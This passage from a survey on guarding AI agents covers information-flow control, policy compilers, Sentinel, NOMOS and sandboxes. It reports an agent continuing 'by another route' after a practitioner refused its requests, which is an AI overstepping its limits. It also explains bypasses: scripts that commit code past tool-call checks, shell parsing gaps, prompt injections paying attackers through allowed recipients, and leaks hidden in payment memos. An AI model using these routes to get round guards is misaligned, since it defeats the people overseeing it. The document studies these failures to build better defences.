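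Devriese and Piessens proved two results about their method for a simple deterministic language. Every program run under the method satisfies noninterference, even if an outsider can measure its timing. If a program already satisfied noninterference, and secrets did not affect whether it finished, it produces the same output as before whenever it finishes normally. A leaking program still runs, but its behaviour changes. For example, the assistant that chose between slots 10 and 11 according to the appointment would offer whichever slot it chooses for an appointment marked "busy".

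If both runs made a call with outside effects, it could take effect twice. For example, the employee would get the same confirmation request twice, so the secret run waits for the public run and reuses her answer. An agent could book a meeting room the same way, with the public run making the booking and the secret run reusing the confirmation.

Multi-execution needs one run per security level, so two levels roughly double the computation, and many separate levels can make it impractical. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) shows that this overhead is hard to avoid, because any mechanism that stops every leak and leaves compliant programs unchanged can be turned into a multi-execution mechanism with at most a polynomial slowdown. The paper's results imply large overheads for multi-execution in general, though it can still be practical with few levels.

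The guarantee for compliant programs doesn't fully apply to language models. A model that lacks information may behave differently, for instance by asking why slot 9 is busy, even if the answer would not have changed its offer. Its output can also vary randomly between runs. These differences may make the assistant less useful, but they can't reveal why a slot is busy, because the public run never received the reason.

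A larger drawback is that the assistant can't use private information even when it would help. If the interview is likely to overrun, a human assistant might avoid offering the next slot, but the public run can't make that choice. In *Secure Multi-Execution*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld extend the method to declassification, the deliberate release of selected secret information. For example, if an invitation depends on whether salaries total less than 2 million, the employee could release only that yes-or-no answer to the public run and accept that the partner may learn it.

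If the scheduling assistant only has to offer times, it may not need the secret run. The company can give it a calendar tool that returns free and busy slots without reasons. One run then provides the same protection, as long as the reasons don't reach the model through the employee's emails or the assistant's saved notes.

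## What a guard has to take on trust

A calendar tool that is supposed to return only free and busy slots keeps the reasons someone is busy private only if it works as described. Similarly, Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that under their system, FORGE, an action the policy denies never runs, but this holds only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and supplies the rules with accurate facts. They leave the correctness of the rules to whoever writes them, because a guard enforces a bad rule as strictly as a good one.

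The other guards depend on the same conditions, so any of them could work as designed and still let the finance assistant leak a salary.

### Actions that bypass the check

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) points out that hiding a tool from the model's list is not enough if the agent can still call it. *ActPlane* (2026) describes a less obvious gap, in which a coding agent runs a script it wrote earlier and the script commits changes to a code repository. A guard that looks for commit commands among the tool calls finds none, even if it checks both the call that wrote the script and the call that ran it. ActPlane instead enforces its rules in the operating system, which handles every program the script starts.

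A guard may also interpret a command differently from the software that runs it. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) found that in eight production coding agents, the shell could do something different from what the checker had approved. Li's remedy is to execute the approved plan directly, without a shell. Agents completed 74 of 100 harmless tasks this way, compared with 93 without a guard.

### Facts outside the agent's context

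A correct rule can give the wrong answer if an attribute is false. The finance assistant may email any business contact. If a partner's contract ended last month and nobody has updated the company's records, the guard will still let the assistant send him a budget.

Some designs keep such facts out of the model's control. In ToolFence, by Li and colleagues, the agent reads a tool catalog that may contain third-party descriptions, while the guard relies on a separate, reviewed list of what each tool does. The list is separate because a description is only a claim by the tool's developer. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a language model label 100 tools from their descriptions and argument formats. The model's full set of action labels matched the human annotators' for 69% of the tools. The annotators saw only the same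 material, so even a perfect match would not verify what the tools do.

Structured records can mislead a guard too. One rule in *NOMOS* allows payments to anyone in the account's transaction history. An attacker could get into that history by sending the employee a small payment, without persuading the model of anything. *NOMOS* acknowledges this weakness. AgentDojo can't test for it because its attacks can edit text in existing records but can't create new ones.

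Sometimes the fact that determines whether a tool call is allowed is in a company database but never reaches the agent. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to share the onboarding folder with David Liu, a new engineer. The folder contains a handbook, a setup guide and a "Team Reference Sheet", and the assistant shares all three. The personnel department had put the sheet there temporarily. It is a planning document with pay guidance, and only personnel staff and managers may read it.

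An agent can violate a policy even when the user asked for the action, the action looks appropriate in context, and no tool result contains the attribute that makes it forbidden. Wu and Gong call this a policy-invisible violation. There is no attacker, and asking the user to confirm wouldn't help if she doesn't know about the restriction either.

They built a benchmark with 60 such violations and 60 similar but harmless cases. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were told to be proactive and avoid unnecessary questions. The models committed violations in 286 of 300 runs on the risky cases. Adding the company's general rules to the prompt reduced this to 122. The models still couldn't look up which files were restricted, so some of the improvement presumably came from general caution.

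### Sentinel's model of the organization

Wu and Gong's guard, Sentinel, has access to the missing facts. It keeps a graph of a simulated organization with 30 contacts, 40 documents, three projects and four groups. Labels record, for example, who may read a document and whether a contact is still active. When the assistant tries to share the onboarding folder, Sentinel does the following:

1. It translates the call into proposed changes to the graph, in this case a "data flows to" link from each file to David.
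2. It adds the links to a temporary copy of the graph.
3. It checks the copy against seven rules. One of them lets documents restricted to personnel staff flow only to people with a suitable role, and David is an engineer.
4. It blocks the call and discards the copy.

Sentinel can also request clarification, for instance when two contacts have the same name. It never blocks reading, but it records every document the agent has opened and treats any later email as if it could contain any of them. Using one label for the model's whole context relies on the same cautious assumption.

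Sentinel judged 93.0% of about 600 recorded runs correctly, compared with 68.8% for a filter that searched the visible text for sums of money and words such as "salary". Sentinel blocked 267 of 304 violations, and the filter blocked 122. Each wrongly flagged five harmless runs. The filter was simple and had no access to the hidden labels, so the comparison mainly shows the value of having those labels.

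The graph contained every relevant fact, so missing information caused none of Sentinel's 37 misses. In ten, Sentinel requested clarification instead of blocking. Thirteen occurred when a model did something Wu and Gong hadn't anticipated in cases they had designed to be harmless.

A real company's records would have gaps. In a separate test on the designed violations, Sentinel blocked all of them when the graph was complete. It blocked 86.8% on average when Wu and Gong deleted a random 10% of the entries, and 51.6% when they deleted half. When they removed only the labels for how internal or external each person and document was, it blocked 40%.

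### Rules that run correctly and are wrong

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied the airline tasks in τ²-Bench, the customer-service benchmark that Palumbo and colleagues also used. The benchmark's tools enforce little of the airline's policy. The cancellation tool, for example, cancels a booking even if the fare rules forbid it. In 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures, the database was wrong but no tool had reported an error. An operator reading the transcript might conclude that the task had succeeded.

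Reddy and colleagues added four gates, short programs that read the database and check a proposed change before it runs. The gates increased the share of successful runs from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same in a second experiment with three times as many runs. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat that experiment, and the confidence interval for the gain starts just above zero.

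The gates also worked when a customer lied to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents handled that task correctly in all 16 runs with the gates and in at most one of 16 without them, because the gate used the booking record instead of the customer's story.

The average gain hides large differences between the gates. Reddy and colleagues counted a refusal as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the call:

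| Gate | Calls refused | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel only eligible bookings | 161 | 161 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| Apply the baggage allowance | 42 | 2 |
| Keep the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. It always returned the same result for the same input, which made its mistakes repeatable but no less frequent. Almost all of the improvement came from the cancellation gate.

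Reddy and colleagues let the original call go ahead if a gate crashes, so that a programming error doesn't block legitimate work. ScopeGate, by Mellafe Zuvic, blocks the call instead, which is safer for payments.

In the benchmark's retail tasks, the tools already reject many forbidden changes. With gates added, 37 of 64 runs succeeded, down from 40, a difference that could be due to chance, and one gate wrongly blocked corrected attempts. When a company controls a tool's code, building the rule into the tool may make a separate gate unnecessary.

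### Compiling a written policy into rules

Writing gates by hand takes time, and many companies already have a policy document. *NOMOS* compiles such a document into rules in four steps:

1. Ordinary code divides the document into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause, five times over. It must choose conditions from a fixed list, such as "the user has not confirmed".
3. Ordinary code compares each proposal with the available tools and their arguments, and repairs or rejects the defective ones.
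4. The compiler keeps the rules that most of the five attempts produced.

The third step found defects in 29 of 79 proposed airline rules and seven of 53 retail rules:

| Defect | Example | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | Every tool is blocked until the customer has proved her identity, including the two tools that check it | 0 | 4 |
| Needless confirmation | The customer must approve a flight-status lookup | 5 | 0 |
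| Missing argument | A condition on insurance guards a tool that has no insurance argument | 8 | 1 |
| Impossible condition | The agent needs a login, but no tool provides one | 5 | 0 |
| No clear scope | A rule applies to every tool | 11 | 2 |

Ten airline rules and five retail rules remained. In a separate experiment with all the checks turned off, eight of 14 airline rules and three of five retail rules could never have worked.

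These checks can't detect a rule that has the wrong meaning. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a ban on sending payment requests while a bill was overdue. To find such mistakes, the developers replay the rules on recorded runs of an unguarded agent and look for rules that refuse nearly every use of a tool in successful runs. The telecom rule refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

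A subtler error went undetected. The airline's policy bars customers from modifying basic economy flights but allows them to upgrade the cabin. The compiled rule blocked upgrades too. The developers had written a separate set of rules by hand to measure violations, but it contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets didn't reveal it.

The developers tested the rules with an open model of 26 billion parameters. The share of database changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on retail tasks. These figures assume that every change needs its own confirmation. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the unguarded rates are 36.8% for airline tasks and 13.6% for retail tasks. The figures also cover only the clauses in the handwritten rules, so a clause missing from both sets is neither enforced nor measured.

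Blocking violations also helped the agent complete airline tasks, raising its chance of succeeding on all three attempts from 23.0% to 37.0%. Its performance on retail tasks did not clearly change.

AgentDojo has no written policies, so the developers wrote a one-page policy for each environment and compiled it:

| Environment | Attack success, unguarded | With NOMOS | Clean utility, unguarded | With NOMOS |
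|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 46.5% | 0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Workspace | 7.3% | 0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The main banking rule permits `send_money` only if the user named the recipient or the recipient appears in the transaction history. It blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but in eight of 288 attack cases the agent obeyed the injection by paying another recipient from the history, which the rule allows. It also blocked payment of a legitimate bill whose account number appeared only in the bill.

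The rules for Slack block far more legitimate tasks because users often ask the agent to act on something it has to find first, such as an article that a colleague posted. A rule that accepts only targets the user named can't distinguish that article's address from one in an injected instruction.

### Tools whose effects a rule can check

Even an accurate rule needs a call it can interpret. Suppose the finance assistant also had a tool that runs Python programs, and proposed these two calls:

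```
send_money(recipient="Paper supplier", amount=180)
run_python(source="import month_end; month_end.run()")
```

The guard can check both arguments of the first call, but the effect of the second depends on a file that the assistant may have written an hour earlier. The program in that file might add up a column of figures or pay every supplier twice. Inspecting the file would help in simple cases, but no procedure can determine what every possible program will do.

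*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes this as a semantic gap between the level at which people write a policy and the level at which a system can enforce it. A company writes rules about payments and customers, while a running program opens files and network connections.

People reviewing commands face the same difficulty. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approving a routine-looking request to run `python3 setup.py` means approving whatever the script contains. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 43% of active command-line users had rules letting interpreters such as Python run without a prompt. In practice, such rules permit almost any command.

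Developers should therefore give agents narrow tools whose arguments describe their effects. If the employee needs monthly totals, a `total_payments(month)` tool is easier to control than Python. A `pay_invoice(invoice_id)` tool could take the account number from the company's supplier records, so the model would never choose the recipient.

Even a narrow tool can leak data through a free-text field. One AgentDojo attack hides private data in the message attached to a payment of zero. NOMOS blocks the payment because the recipient is unknown, but it would allow the same message to a known payee.

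Coding agents need more than narrow tools because they write and run programs. A sandbox can restrict which files and network addresses a program reaches, regardless of its code. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) observed no harm from attacks under a strict sandbox. However, agents completed only six of eight harmless runs in one test and 12 of 24 in another, because the sandbox blocked legitimate uploads. When a trusted program outside the sandbox sent uploads to an approved address, the harmless tasks worked again, but those uploads could also leak secrets.

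### Who pays for the errors

When a guard refuses legitimate work, as NOMOS did on most Slack tasks, the employee has to do the work herself or find someone who can change the rule. The agent may also look for a way around the refusal. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then continued by another route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the intended limit.

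Asking for approval leaves the judgment to the user. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. It also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers weren't protecting their own projects, but the decline is consistent with fatigue.

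Standing rules could reduce prompts. Yan asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action, another relied on a model's review, and a third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group using them blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than the group that approved every action.

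The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Yan notes that a rule settles a question in advance only if the user is willing to commit to an answer.

Labels and settings create work for administrators. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone must configure each new capability. NOMOS needs people to prepare its list of conditions, which has 34 entries for the three customer-service domains. For Sentinel, a company would have to keep records of staff, partners and documents up to date. Some records matter much more than others. Deleting the single best-connected outside contact reduced the share of violations that Sentinel blocked by 23.3%, while eight of the 26 critical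 entries made no difference when Wu and Gong deleted them one at a time.

Out-of-date records are also hard to notice. Sentinel never blocked a harmless action, however many entries Wu and Gong deleted. A missing label may therefore go unnoticed in normal use, like the mistaken permissions that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about. The company has to look for such gaps, for instance by regularly testing the guard with calls it should refuse.
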